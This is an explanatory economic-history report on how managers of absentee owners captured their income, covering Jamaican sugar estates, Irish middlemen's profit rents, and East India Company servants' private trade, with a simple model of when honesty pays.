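# Absentee owners and the managers who captured their income

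## How can a manager end up with the owner's income?

An absentee owner holds title to property but lives elsewhere and leaves others to manage it. Landlords in England who drew rents from Ireland were absentees, as were the sugar planters who went home to Britain and left agents in charge of their Caribbean plantations and the people they had enslaved there. A shareholder who has never visited the company's offices is in much the same position. The economist Thorstein Veblen popularised the phrase "absentee ownership" with his 1923 book of that title, but the practice is centuries older. Critics usually complained that absentees drained a country of its wealth, but some of that wealth never reached the owner. Stewards, tenants, company employees and factors (agents who bought and sold for a merchant or company in another place) handled it first, and some of them grew rich. In this report,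 "local manager" refers to all of them.

The owner lets the manager decide what to plant, whom to hire, and when and at what price to sell. The manager also knows more about the farm, because the owner learns about it through letters. The owner keeps the title, which carries the power to sell the property or dismiss the manager, and a claim to whatever income remains after the bills. But the owner relies mostly on the manager to report how much remains.

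*The Letters of Simon Taylor of Jamaica to Chaloner Arcedekne, 1765-1775* show what information an absentee owner had. Arcedekne owned Golden Grove, a sugar plantation, and had just sailed for England. In April 1765 Taylor, one of his agents, wrote that the sugar was as fine as sugar could be, that not a mule or steer had died since the harvest began and that the enslaved workers were happy. Arcedekne could check some of what Taylor told him, because a London merchant house received the sugar and could count the casks. But ten casks went for sale in Jamaica at 33 shillings a hundredweight, and his only evidence of that price was Taylor's letter. Nobody in London could tell how many casks a better-run plantation would have sent.

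Owners put up with this because they gain by it. Fama and Jensen (1983) attribute the survival of such arrangements partly to specialisation, since the people with capital to risk need not be the people who know how to run the business. But owners also lose something by acting through someone else, and economists call this loss agency cost. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, a founding work of the formal theory, divide it into three parts: what the owner spends on watching and restraining the manager, what the manager may spend on guarantees of good conduct, and what the owner still loses because the manager's decisions differ somewhat from the ones that would suit the owner best. Some loss of this kind is normal in any delegation, even when the manager is honest. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same problems of information, discretion and loyalty when the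 delegate is an AI system.

### The channels

The simplest way for a manager to capture the owner's income involves no dishonesty. An owner lets land at a fixed rent for a long term, the land rises in value, and the tenant sublets it at a higher rent. The Irish middleman, who leased from a landlord and sublet to the people who farmed, lived on the difference between the two rents.

A manager can also run a side business on the owner's assets, as employees of the East India Company did when they traded for their own profit from the Company's posts in Asia. The owner pays for the premises and the reputation, and the manager keeps the earnings. The owner's books may still be accurate, since the side business does not appear in them.

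A manager may also have something to sell to the estate. John Kelly, the overseer at Golden Grove, owned a "jobbing gang", a group of enslaved labourers whom he could hire out. In April 1765 he advised hiring extra labourers to get the cane in before the May rains. This may have been good advice. Taylor thought a late harvest would delay planting and hurt the crop of 1767, and he consulted a colleague, Malcolm Laing, before agreeing. This was roughly what Fama and Jensen regard as the common safeguard, in which some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. But Taylor then left Kelly to find the labourers, at "the most moderate price". The letters do not show whose labourers Kelly hired, but he had a motive to hire his own, and the owner in England could not have told whether his advice was sound or self-serving.

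A manager can also gain at the owner's expense when the fee depends on sales rather than profit. The attorneys who ran Jamaican estates for absentees took five or six per cent of the crop's sale price, according to *Jamaica's Plantocracy*, a blog history (Campbell, 2020). (An "attorney" was someone with legal power to act for the owner, and most needed no legal training.) Suppose an attorney on six per cent spends £1,100 of the owner's money to raise an extra £1,000 worth of sugar. The attorney gains £60 and the owner loses £160. Capping the rate does not fix this, because the commission still grows with receipts, whatever the costs. *Trustees, Attorneys and Executors (Accounts and General)*, a statute on the site of Jamaica's Ministry of Justice, sets such a cap. It limits executors and trustees who have taken commission on money received to a total of six per cent of that money.

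Most people think first of false accounts, which are hard to measure. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) describes one way to measure them, from an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. Surveyors dug core samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material had gone in, asked nearby suppliers what it cost and asked villagers what they had earned. They then compared the total with the village's reported spending. Because some sand and gravel is lost even in honest construction, Olken's team also built four short roads and surveyed them in the same way. In villages that faced only the usual small chance of an audit, about 28 per cent of the reported spending on the roads was missing.

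The last way is to lend the owner money. An owner who has already spent next year's income asks the manager, or the merchant who sells the crop, for an advance, and the lender takes a mortgage on the property. If the lender also controls the income that should repay the debt, he can let the debt grow until the owner has to give up the property. The *Herbert Jarrett James letter book 1821-1840* gives the outline of a possible case, with a Jamaican estate under mortgage to one John Wedderburn from 1792, a suit in Chancery, and a sale in 1805 with £27,456 still owed at six per cent interest. Forced sales later became common. The West India Committee's *Supplement to Cust's West Indian Estates* (2024), a copy of a Victorian text, counts 154 estates that a commission for indebted West Indian property had sold since May 1862, including 52 in Jamaica and 34 in Antigua. But a forced sale shows only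 that the owner owed more than the estate could pay. Evidence of capture would have to show that the lender held income back or got the estate for less than another buyer would have paid.

### What counts as capture

A manager captures income by keeping, lawfully or not, what the owner could have had under a workable alternative arrangement. The law alone is a poor guide to capture, since a middleman's legal profit could be many times larger than a servant's petty theft. We also can't measure capture by the gap between what the property yields and what reaches the owner.

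Suppose a tenant pays the owner 60 a year and collects 100 from subtenants. If the owner collected directly, a rent collector would cost 10 and subtenants who fell behind would leave 15 unpaid, so the owner would end up with 75. The tenant has therefore captured 15 of the 40 that the tenant keeps. The other 25 pays for work and risk that somebody had to take on. If the owner could not have found a trustworthy collector, direct collection was not workable, and the tenant may have captured nothing despite having a high income.

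A fixed rent also protects the owner, because the tenant still owes the 60 when prices fall. A fair comparison has to cover the whole lease, not only the years in which prices rose, and take into account what the parties could have known when they signed it.

Asking the question this way excludes several kinds of loss, including bad luck. A week after his cheerful report of 16 April 1765, Taylor wrote that a flood had put nearly all of Golden Grove under water, carried off five bridges and drowned livestock. No other manager could have prevented the rain. Arcedekne heard this from the same man who had promised him a fine crop, but he could have checked it, because Taylor said the flood had damaged almost every estate in the parish, including Taylor's own. An absentee can also compare his estate with its neighbours when the market falls. If estates with resident owners lose as much as his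 does, the manager is probably not the reason.

Incompetence is harder to distinguish because it looks like theft to an absent owner. A manager who lets the mill rot leaves the owner poorer than a better manager would have, but nobody has taken the lost income. The loss is an agency cost, and it counts as capture only to the extent that the manager drew pay or fees the owner could have avoided.

Owners also ruined themselves. *The Finances of Sir Thomas Stapleton in the Early Nineteenth Century* describes an Englishman who became Baron Le Despencer in 1788, aged 21, with lands worth some £8,000 a year. He also inherited many unpaid bills and an estate in poor repair. The paper attributes his plight mainly to a taste for grand living that he could not control while prices soared, so a thieving steward isn't needed to explain it.

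The manager's gain may also differ from the owner's loss. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) point out in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that employers sometimes tolerate a little taking as part of the pay, as when waiters finish the wine after a company function. If wages are lower to allow for it, the employer loses nothing. In other cases the loss is much bigger than the gain. Employees who choose flights to earn personal bonus miles almost certainly cost the firm more in fares than the free trips are worth to them. An estimate of what managers took may therefore be well below what their conduct cost the owner.

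### When honesty pays

Many managers could have stolen from the owner but did not. Some were honest. For the rest, keeping the post could be worth more than what they could steal.

Suppose a manager earns W a year and could earn U elsewhere. The manager has one chance to steal a sum G. With probability p the owner finds out and dismisses the manager, who keeps the money. The manager values next year's income at d times this year's, the year after at d times that, and so on. Added up over all future years, an income of 1 a year starting next year is worth d/(1−d) today. Dismissal would replace W by U in every one of those years, so it would cost the manager d/(1−d) × (W−U). But it happens only with probability p. Honesty therefore pays if

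G ≤ p × d/(1−d) × (W−U).

This is the honesty condition. If W = 100, U = 60 and d = 0.9, future years together count as much as nine years' income today, so losing the post costs the manager 9 × (100 − 60) = 360. If the owner has an even chance of finding out (p = 0.5), the manager does best not to take any sum up to 180. If p = 0.1, the limit is 36, about four months' salary.

The condition assumes that the manager cares only about how much money they make on average. It also assumes that dismissal is permanent and is the only punishment, and that the next employer pays U even to a manager dismissed for theft. The owner discovers the theft within the year or never, always dismisses a manager caught stealing, and never dismisses an honest one by mistake. The post has no end date. The limit is the same whether the manager has one chance to steal G or a chance every year.

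Changing the assumptions changes the limit, in some cases by a lot.

| Case | Limit when p = 0.5 | Limit when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed manager keeps the stolen sum | 180 | 36 |
| Dismissed manager has to give it back | 360 | 40 |
| Manager keeps it, but has only one more year in the post anyway | 18 | 3.6 |

Taking the money back helps a great deal when the owner often finds out, but hardly at all when the owner seldom does. Absentee owners should have worried most about the bottom row, because a manager who plans to go home next year has very little to lose.

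The closest published model to the honesty condition is in Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. Its workers shirk instead of stealing, but the logic is similar. A worker who could immediately get an equally good job has no reason to fear being fired, so the employer has to pay more than the worker could get elsewhere. The pay needed rises when detection is less likely, or when the worker has better alternatives, cares less about the future or is likely to leave soon anyway. In the example above, an owner with a one-in-ten chance of discovering a theft of 180 would have to pay 260 a year to prevent it, against 60 elsewhere. That premium of 200 is an agency cost, and whether it is also capture again depends on whether a cheaper arrangement would have worked.

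One candidate is a bond, a sum that the manager deposits and forfeits if caught. With pay left at 100 and p at 0.1, the bond would have to be 1,440, more than fourteen years' salary, to protect the same 180. In theory, a large enough bond makes watching almost unnecessary. Dickens and colleagues asked why employers still spend so much on watching, and found that the likeliest reasons were that the law restricts penalty clauses and that harsh punishments damage morale. The economists Becker and Stigler proposed selling the post to the manager for a large entry fee, but Olken notes that the employer is then tempted to dismiss people without cause.

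The remaining term, p, depends on what an inspection finds as well as on how likely one is. In the Indonesian experiment, the government told some villages that an audit was certain, where the usual chance was 4 per cent, and missing spending fell from 28 to 19 per cent. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which don't prove theft. So an owner can inspect every year and still have a low p if the inspections never find enough to justify dismissal. The auditors also did not check who got the jobs, and the audits raised the chance that a project head's relatives got paid work on the road, compared with other villagers, by about 14 percentage points.

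Good pay is not much use without some checking, because the condition multiplies the two. Olken cites work by Di Tella and Schargrodsky that compared the prices public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Prices fell by about 15 per cent at first, then settled at about 10 per cent below the old level as monitoring eased. Across the whole period, hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid no less than the others. After allowing for how closely the city was checking, the researchers found that higher pay went with lower prices only in the later phase, when monitoring had loosened but not stopped.

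W can include what the manager expects to steal in the future as well as his salary. Niehaus and Sukhtankar, whose work Olken also describes, studied an Indian public works scheme in which officials put invented workers on the rolls. When fraud on projects that paid by the day became more lucrative, officials stole less from projects that paid by the piece, because the theft they expected to commit later made their posts more valuable to keep. An absentee's manager who seemed careful with large sums may have been protecting a steady income from stealing small ones.

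## How much of Ireland's rent did the middlemen keep?

Many Irish landlords of the eighteenth century had no dealings with the people who farmed their land. They leased it in large tracts to middlemen. Each middleman owed a fixed yearly rent, the head rent, and kept anything his undertenants paid above that, the profit rent. Middlemen usually held long leases and sublet on shorter ones, according to the public reference site Ask About Ireland. A middleman could therefore raise his undertenants' rents every few years while his own stayed the same. Some undertenants also sublet. The lands of Trinity College Dublin had three or four layers of middlemen, according to the encyclopedia article *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*.

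Landlords, and absentees above all, let land to middlemen to save themselves trouble. Land far from markets was hard to manage, and a few wealthy tenants could guarantee a steady income from it. Irish landlords defended the practice to the English farming writer Arthur Young, who recorded their argument in *Of the Tenantry of Ireland; Of the Labouring Poor*, part of an account of his travels in the late 1770s. They said the cottars, who held a cabin and a scrap of ground, were so poor that no gentleman could count on them to pay on time. He therefore let the land to a wealthier tenant at a lower rent, and that tenant's profit was his reward for collecting the money and being liable for it. Young came to detest the system, but he thought this argument had some truth.

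### Why the leases ran so long

Some of the leases had no end date. Much of the land lay waste during the wars of the seventeenth century, and a Protestant tenant had to be able to defend it as well as farm it. Young thought that landlords had granted leases for ever to attract such tenants and then kept doing so from habit. A royal commission under the Earl of Devon, which took evidence on Irish land in 1844, found another old form still widespread. NCSE's *The Tenure of Land in Ireland*, a set of newspaper extracts from the commission's report, puts about a seventh of the country under leases for lives that the tenant could renew for ever. The tenant paid a fine, sometimes a token one, whenever one of the people named in the lease died. The commissioners supposed that absentee owners had invented the arrangement so that somebody would acknowledge their title from time to time.

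The more ordinary lease for lives named three people and ran until the last of them died. Some leases also set a number of years. Durrus History (2016), a local history blog, lists an 1823 lease in the town of Bantry for three lives or 61 years. Young saw farms that had just come back to their owners after fifty, sixty and even seventy years. A lease for lives counted in law as a freehold, which could carry a vote in county elections. The Ulster Historical Foundation connects the spread of these leases in the late eighteenth century with politics, and notes that landlords later went back to letting at will because it gave them more control. A landlord who wanted tenants to vote as he wished could therefore have good reason to sign a lease that was bad for his rents.

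Under the penal laws, the anti-Catholic statutes that Parliament passed mostly in the reign of Queen Anne, Catholics could not buy land, hold leases for lives, or take leases of more than 31 years. Young adds in *Of Religion; Price of Provisions; Roads, Cars* that if a Catholic's rent was less than two-thirds of the land's full improved value, anyone who reported it could take over the lease. Nor could a Catholic pay a lump sum to lower the rent. The two-thirds rule probably applied to the land's value when the parties signed the lease. If so, a Catholic middleman could not start with a low rent but could profit if the land later rose in value. In 1771 Parliament allowed Catholics leases of 61 years, but only on ten to fifty acres of bog, and the lease was void if the tenant had not reclaimed the bog within 21 years.

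These laws did not stop Catholics from being middlemen. Whelan (1995), in *An Underground gentry*, argues that the descendants of Catholic landowners who had lost their estates survived as middlemen and large farmers, and continued to lead their communities. On the Bantry estate the O'Sullivans, the original owners, were still largely in place as middlemen. The 31-year limit on leases to Catholics also had a benefit for the landlord, probably an unintended one. He got the land back from a Catholic long before he would have got it back from a Protestant who had named three healthy children in the lease.

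### What a fixed rent costs when land rises

A landlord lets a tract to a middleman for £400 a year, its full value at the time. Land values rise, and some years later the undertenants are paying £1,000 a year. The middleman still owes £400, so he keeps £600 a year until the lease ends. The lease entitles him to this money, so he has broken no promise and the landlord has no ground for dismissing him. The honesty condition therefore doesn't help the landlord.

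The £600 overstates the middleman's share of the rent over the whole lease, because he did not receive that much from the start. If the value grows by 3 per cent a year, it takes about 31 years to rise from £400 to £1,000. The longer the lease, the larger the middleman's share of the total rent.

| Length of lease | Undertenants' rents in the last year | Middleman's share of all rent over the lease |
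|---|---|---|
| 21 years | £722 | 27% |
| 31 years | £971 | 38% |
| 60 years | £2,288 | 63% |

Young recommended 21-year leases for the people who actually farmed. The law allowed Catholics leases of up to 31 years, and sixty years was within the range he had seen for leases of three lives. Growth of 3 per cent a year for sixty years is a lot to assume, and a run of bad prices would sharply reduce the sixty-year figure.

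These figures are also gross, and three costs may need to be deducted. Many middlemen paid an entry fine, a lump sum at the start of the lease in return for a lower rent. Some spent money on the land. All had to collect from people who sometimes could not pay. Comparing a payment at the start with rents years later requires an interest rate. Young's figures in *Extent of Ireland; Soil, Climate; Rental; Products* suggest a little under 5 per cent, since he found land selling on average for 21 years' rent. At 5 per cent, a fine of £1,000 is worth £64 a year over 31 years. A middleman who spends £2,000 on drains and fences with 21 years left on his lease needs £156 a year to recover the money with interest before they pass to the landlord. The allowance below for collection and bad debts is a guess.

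| In a year when the land is worth £1,000 | £ |
|---|---|
| Rents due from undertenants | 1,000 |
| Head rent | −400 |
| Yearly value of a £1,000 entry fine | −64 |
| Recovery of £2,000 spent on the land | −156 |
| Collection and unpaid rents | −150 |
| Left to the middleman | 230 |

On these assumptions, well under half of the £600 could count as captured income. Even the £230 looks like capture partly in hindsight, because the middleman would still have owed £400 if the undertenants' rents had fallen to £350. The fine may also have gone to an earlier landlord. If he spent the £1,000, his heir was left with only the low rent and might well have blamed the middleman.

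The example overstates the landlords' income in one respect, because it assumes they let to middlemen at full value. The landlords Young met deliberately let below full value to give middlemen a reason to take the job.

Of these deductions, Young allowed almost nothing for investment. He found that many middlemen lived in Dublin, Bath, London or the country towns rather than on the land, and that those who did live on it rarely improved it. He could not tell their farms from the cottars' fields around them, and he blamed packs of hounds and hard drinking. Comments from 1755 and 1775 in Durrus History's *Catholic Middlemen on the Kenmare and Lansdowne Estates 1755 and 1775* (2015) are just as hostile, describing middlemen idling in the alehouse on what they squeezed from some poor dairyman. But these comments came from estates that had an interest in finding fault. One complaint was that the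 middlemen's children went to a dancing school at three shillings a quarter, which doesn't suggest great wealth.

Young also doubted that middlemen made the landlord's rent more secure. He knew of cases in which the middleman had kept the undertenants' rents and paid the landlord nothing, and the landlord had then seized the undertenants' goods for rent they had already paid. Several large landowners told him that small occupiers were the best payers on their estates and the gentlemen tenants much the worst. If they were right, landlords could let directly to the occupiers and were paying middlemen for security they did not get. However, most of this testimony comes from years when rents were rising, which are a poor test of whether middlemen made rent more secure.

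### The contemporary figures

The best-known figures of the period measure the incomes of absentee owners. In 1729 Thomas Prior's *A list of the absentees of Ireland* set out the yearly value of the estates and incomes that Irish owners spent abroad. Fifty years later Young, in *Tythes, Church Lands; Absentees; Population; Public Works*, drew up a new list totalling £732,700 a year, with entries ranging from £31,000 for Lord Donegall to £500 for a few men, including Edmund Burke. But a landlord's rental covers only what his own tenants owe him, so it excludes whatever a middleman kept. Some defenders of middlemen told Young that the middlemen's profit rents at least stayed in Ireland. Young agreed that sending rents to England was an evil, but thought it small compared with the damage middlemen did to farming.

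Young's estimate of the whole country's rent comes closer. He multiplied each county's average rent by its acreage and got a total of £5,293,312. He thought the true figure was probably above £6 million, partly because his informants had averaged rents over every kind of tenancy, and he wanted to know what the people on the land paid, including the middlemen's profit. The two figures differ by about £700,000, some 12 per cent of the larger. The middlemen's share could be lower than this, because part of the difference allows for county figures that Young suspected were too low, or higher, because his averages already included some rents that undertenants paid.

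Young's most striking figures concern the Church of Ireland. The archbishop of Armagh had an income of £8,000 a year, and people told Young that a private owner could have let the archbishop's lands for nearly £100,000. For the bishop of Derry the figures were £7,000 and about £50,000, and for the archbishop of Cashel £4,000 and nearly £30,000. If these figures are right, 86 to 92 per cent of the land's rental value went to people other than the owner. Young had the land values only from conversation, and he does not say how the tenants and their undertenants divided the gain. Still, the figures would have to be wildly wrong for the bishops' share to be normal. A bishop held the land only while he held the office, so he had little to gain from waiting for an old lease to run out.

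Trinity College was a corporate owner too, and kept its middlemen longer than most. *The Trinity College estates, 1800-1923* (MacCarthy 1992) studies its land in sixteen counties and what the book's summary calls a "uniquely complex middleman system". According to Patrick Walsh's *TCD's Forgotten Tenantry*, the estates covered 190,000 acres and had 71,000 people on them in 1843. Walsh puts the College's famine relief at £2,000, just under a tenth of a year's rental income, which implies an income of a little over £20,000, or about two shillings an acre. This is very low, but it doesn't prove that middlemen captured the rent, because much of the land was in Kerry and Donegal, where Young had found average rents of only 2s 10d and 1s 6d per Irish acre, which was more than half as big again as an English one.

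The most direct accusation came from John Sadleir, an MP. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July 1849 that he personally knew of cases in which the College had turned down offers from the people farming its land and let it to middlemen for much less. If so, the owner turned down a better arrangement it had been offered, which is what capture requires. When another member challenged him to name an instance, Sadleir replied that he had made no charge against the College and that its authorities probably felt compelled to keep to their system. He gave no sums, and some of the high offers may have come from poor farmers who could not have paid them.

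vLex's *The Estate of Maxwell Close*, a law report of 1905, gives exact figures for one Trinity middleman, who owed the College £1,836 a year and kept £117 after his outgoings, about 6 per cent of the two sums combined. By then land courts had set the undertenants' rents, in most cases twice, and an Act of 1851 let the head rent he owed the College move with prices every ten years. His margin is little guide to 1780, but it suggests how small a middleman's profit could become once the head rent was no longer fixed and he could not raise the rents below him.

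The middleman's share of the rent depended more on the age of his lease than on anything he did, so no single percentage applies to Ireland as a whole. A new lease at full rent left him very little, while an old lease on land that had since risen in value could leave him most of the income.

### Removing the middleman

A landlord could seldom break a lease, so he waited for it to run out and then let the land directly to the farmers. Young found that the "most enlightened landlords" had already done this over a considerable part of the country, and that their rents came in better than before. By 1845, letting to middlemen was rare, according to the Devon Commission. The Commission heard over a thousand witnesses, though some have called it a "landlords' Commission", according to the State Library of Queensland's *Foreshadowing famine disaster* (2023). One witness described what could happen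 when a middleman went, in evidence reproduced online in DIPPAM's *Law and practice in respect to the occupation of land in Ireland*.

The witness, a Catholic clergyman, had asked local people what they used to pay David Mellifont, a middleman, and what they now paid the landlord, Lord Kenmare. Land that Mellifont had let for £160 now cost £230, and another piece had gone from £76 16s to £150. Together the rents had risen from about £237 to £380, or 60 per cent, even though Mellifont had set his during the French wars, when farm prices were high.

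The clergyman did not say what head rent Mellifont had paid, so we can't work out Mellifont's profit. But £143 of Kenmare's new income came from higher rents on the farmers, and Mellifont had never received it. A landlord who compared his rental before and after would have attributed the whole increase to removing the middleman. The clergyman was hostile to Kenmare, who was evicting his parishioners, and was repeating what they had told him. He also criticised Mellifont, saying that Mellifont usually chose a poor tenant who would promise more rent than the land could yield. Young had been sure that middlemen oppressed the cottars far more than head landlords did, but the evidence from this estate is against him.

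The fall in farm prices after the war ended in 1815 helped landlords reduce the middlemen's share. Whether a middleman still made a profit depended on when he had signed his lease. If two middlemen each collected £1,000 a year from undertenants during the war, and those rents then fell by a third, the one with an old head rent of £400 would still clear £267 a year. The one who had agreed to £800 at the height of the war would lose £133 a year, and would have to pay it from his savings, default, or press his undertenants harder. Another witness in the DIPPAM evidence said in 1844 that produce fetched less than half of what it probably had when landlords set the rents, and that he knew of no case in which rents had fallen to match. Farmers evidently bore a good part of the loss.

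The middlemen who remained by then often held old leases. In one district, according to evidence in DIPPAM, nearly the only leases left were those between head landlords and middlemen, and most other people held at will. A witness in DIPPAM said that in another parish Lord Lansdowne let directly to all his tenants but one, while on the College's land there were two or three people between owner and farmer. The College must have known this, because it had paid for a survey of everyone living on its estates. Hansard for July 1845 puts the survey's cost at £3,000, roughly a seventh of a year's rent on Walsh's figures. Yet in 1902 a minister told the Commons that almost all of the College's land was still on perpetual leases to people who sublet it (Hansard 1902).

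A landlord who let directly needed a land agent to collect the rent. The agent kept a percentage or earned a salary, and sent the rest to the owner. The owner gained when rents rose and lost when they fell, and he could dismiss the agent. But the agent might cheat him, which had hardly been an issue with a middleman who owed a fixed sum. Judging by the complaints, the Devon Commission feared that agents and bailiffs had once taken bribes "too generally", and it thought the practice was dying out but had not stopped. A bribe from a prospective tenant cost the owner money if the farm was then let for less than it was worth.

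Even an honest agent could be of little use. Young thought absentees wanted only punctual remittances from their agents. Some agents ran numerous estates from Dublin, and although the commissioners found several of these estates well managed, they wanted the principal agent to live on or near the estate. Owners did not always choose agents on merit. Later in the nineteenth century, Walsh relates, Trinity's provost Richard McDonnell gave the agency for some of the College's Kerry land to his son-in-law, who had served in the Punjab.

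### Was absence itself to blame?

Opinion on absentee landlords was as divided at the time as it has been since. William Neilson Hancock's *On Irish absenteeism*, a paper he read in Dublin in January 1850, quotes people who called absenteeism "the monster evil of Ireland" and others who saw little harm in it. Young largely agreed with the critics. He thought the money sent abroad mattered less than the way distant owners discouraged improvement, because a landlord who never saw his tenants' misery would do nothing about it. He also listed exceptions. Lord Shelburne had made great efforts to bring in English farming, and the Duke of Devonshire had paid for a bridge at Lismore.

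Comparing absentees' estates with residents' is unfair because absentees were especially likely to use middlemen where land was remote or hard to manage, and such land would have been poor whoever ran it. History Home, a teaching site, estimates that a third to a half of Irish landowners were absentees before 1845, and that many of them lived elsewhere in Ireland rather than in England. England had absentees too. In parts of Lincolnshire, only 7 per cent of parishes had a large landowner in permanent residence, yet the county is not usually described as ruined. Residence did not guarantee good farming either. The rich graziers of Limerick and Tipperary lived on some of the best land in Ireland, but Young thought them as slovenly as the poorest cottars.

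In *Why Ireland Starved*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr tested several explanations of Irish poverty against statistics. He rejected overpopulation, British exploitation and an evil land system as explanations. He blamed low productivity and a shortage of buildings, equipment and other physical capital, and traced both in part to constant conflict between landlords and tenants. Absentees may have contributed to that conflict, and to the shortage of capital when they failed to invest.

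Solar (2015), in *Why Ireland Starved and the Big Issues in Pre-Famine Irish Economic History*, objects that Mokyr relied on comparisons between counties, which differed much less from one another than Ireland did from the rest of Europe. Such comparisons cannot detect something that held back every county alike. Absentees could therefore have contributed to Ireland's poverty even if the county data show only a weak link between the two. A strong link would still leave most of that poverty unexplained.

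### Debt, famine and forced sale

Many landlords were in financial trouble before the potato failed in 1845. The Bantry estate covered some 40,000 acres, much of it mountain and bog, and in June 1837 a receiver took charge of its rents over a debt of £46,153. Many of the larger tenants, Catholic and Protestant, were doing well at the time, according to Durrus History. This could be because old leases had left the profits with the tenants, or because the family had borrowed too much. To decide between these explanations, we would need the head rents, the undertenants' rents and the dates of the loans.

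A landlord could not easily sell a few farms to pay off his debts. Family settlements and other charges usually covered the whole estate, and the Devon Commission found that the expense and delay of dividing the land deterred owners, even where selling in lots would have raised more. So the debts remained, and landlords owed interest whether or not their tenants paid rent. During the famine, a great many tenants could not pay. On Trinity's estates in Kerry alone, the population fell by 5,879 between 1841 and 1851.

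In 1849 Parliament set up the Encumbered Estates Court, which could sell an indebted estate at the request of its owner or a creditor. The Court sold the land free of the old claims and divided the money among the creditors. Parliament later copied the scheme for the sugar estates of the West Indies. Middlemen may have helped to bring some owners before the Court by keeping rents that could have paid the interest. But a low income alone did not force a sale, because the estate also had to be in debt. Trinity had more middlemen than almost any other owner, and it came through the famine with enough money to begin its new Museum Building in 1852. It was still demanding prompt payment during the War of Independence, when Wilson Gun, one of its head tenants in Kerry, could not pay because his own tenants had stopped paying him. The College lost that land to the farmers under the Land Act of 1923.

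## How did East India Company servants grow rich at the shareholders' expense?

From 1600 the English East India Company held a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its shareholders elected directors in London, who sent orders to a governor and council in each main settlement in India. The councils supervised the employees, whom the Company called servants. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012), a critical history of the Company, reports that more than a fifth of the shareholders lived in the Netherlands by the late 1760s. From there they could not easily watch even the directors. Unlike an Irish landlord, who had a fixed rent to rely on, shareholders received a dividend that depended on what the servants paid for goods in Asia and what those goods fetched in London.

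India was six to eight months' sailing from London, and a reply took as long again, so years could pass before the Company punished an offence. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, point out that the directors got most of their news of Asian markets from the servants they were trying to judge. Josiah Child, who dominated the Company in the 1680s, complained to Madras in 1687 that its officials acted as if they were his equals, ignoring or twisting plain orders. The accounts did not settle such disputes. *From Ledger to Budget* rates the Company's bookkeeping as quite advanced for its time but not very reliable as a general balance sheet.

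### Low pay and private trade

The Company paid its servants badly. A writer, or junior clerk, started on about £5 a year. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* adds that promotion went by seniority and tenure was insecure. Men took these jobs largely because they could trade for themselves.

For most of the seventeenth century the Company took part in the "country trade", which carried goods from one Asian port to another. It might ship cotton cloth from Surat to Batavia, now Jakarta, sell it there, and spend the proceeds on pepper for England. But it did worse at this than its Dutch rival, and between 1667 and 1680 it withdrew and left the trade to individuals. It kept the trade between Asia and England for itself, apart from a limited cargo allowance for ships' officers. Servants had to swear an oath and sign a bond not to deal in the Company's goods. Edward Barlow, a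 ship's mate who later traded privately himself, recalled bonds of £500 or £1,000 in 1682. He left it to people's own consciences to judge how well they had kept the oath.

Servants probably took little of the shareholders' income through ordinary country trade. The Company had tried that trade itself and given it up, and it would have had to pay its servants more if they hadn't been able to trade privately. Shareholders lost when servants traded with the Company's money, delayed its ships or bought its goods badly because they were busy with their own trade.

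The Company paid such low salaries that it had to rely on the value of this trade to keep servants honest, but they might not live to enjoy it. Erikson and Bearman cite death rates in the Company's service of 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season. In the first example of the honesty condition, a 15 per cent chance of dying each year would cut the limit from 180 to about 65. Slow letters further weakened the threat of dismissal, because a servant who planned to sail home before a reply could arrive had no reason to fear it.

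### How servants made their fortunes

Captains could profit by returning late. The Company hired its ships and owed their owners a penalty, called demurrage, when a voyage overran. A captain who stayed an extra season to carry his own goods between Asian ports kept the profit, while the Company paid the penalty. Erikson and Bearman report that demurrage probably cost as much as 36 per cent of total profits in some seasons, though bad weather must account for part of that. The Company could not easily replace such captains, because the shipowners sold the captaincies and a captain could leave his to an heir. Becker and Stigler's proposal to sell posts assumed that the employer would receive the fee and keep the power to dismiss, but the Company had neither until it reformed the system in the 1780s.

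On land, some servants "borrowed" Company funds for their own ventures. In Bengal they also misused the dastak, a pass that exempted the Company's goods from customs duty, by using it for their private goods or selling passes to Asian merchants. This directly cost the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, revenue. But the misuse was also one of the grievances, along with the Company's fortifications and its sheltering of an opponent, that led the nawab Siraj-ud-Daula to seize Calcutta in 1756. London newspapers put the Company's loss at £2,250,000.

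Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook Calcutta. In June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with the help of conspirators at court and put one of them, Mir Jafar, on the throne. Company servants then pushed deeper into Bengal's internal trade. In 1762 a later nawab, Mir Kasim, protested that the Company's agents took goods by force for a quarter of their value and made people pay five rupees for things worth one. He then abolished internal customs duties for everyone, which made the Company's duty-free passes worthless. The Company went to war with him, so its shareholders were now paying for an army that protected their servants' private profits.

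Company servants could make far more from Indian rulers' presents than from their salaries. According to Robins, Clive received £234,000 after Plassey. Over the next eight years the Company put four nawabs on the throne, and its leading servants collected presents totalling £2.2 million. These presents left the nawabs with less money to pay the Company, though the shareholders would not have received all of it if the servants had refused it. Mir Jafar also gave Clive the revenue from land that the Company held, so the Company owed Clive about £30,000 a year, nearly 1 per cent of its share capital of some £3.2 million.

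In 1764 the shareholders banned presents, but the Calcutta council ignored the ban and took another £114,000 when a new nawab succeeded in February 1765. If ten men had shared this equally, each would have received £11,400. Under the honesty condition, with an even chance of discovery and no allowance for early death, a councillor would have refused his share only if his post was worth about £2,500 a year more than his next best job, or £25,000 more if he meant to go home after another year.

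Servants could also profit from the Company's purchases. A man who placed its orders could give a contract to a friend, or to himself under another name, and overcharge. Warren Hastings, then governor-general, complained in 1782 that everything the Company bought for shipment home cost it 30, 40 or even 50 per cent more than it should. If he was right, the Company overpaid by between £230,000 and £330,000 on every £1 million it spent on these goods, about as much as the shareholders received in a year. Some of the excess may have been waste, and Hastings had an interest in blaming others. It certainly did not go to the weavers, since by one estimate the Company's agents paid them 15 to 40 per cent less than they could have got in the public market. Some agents also classed good cloth as substandard so that they could resell it at a profit.

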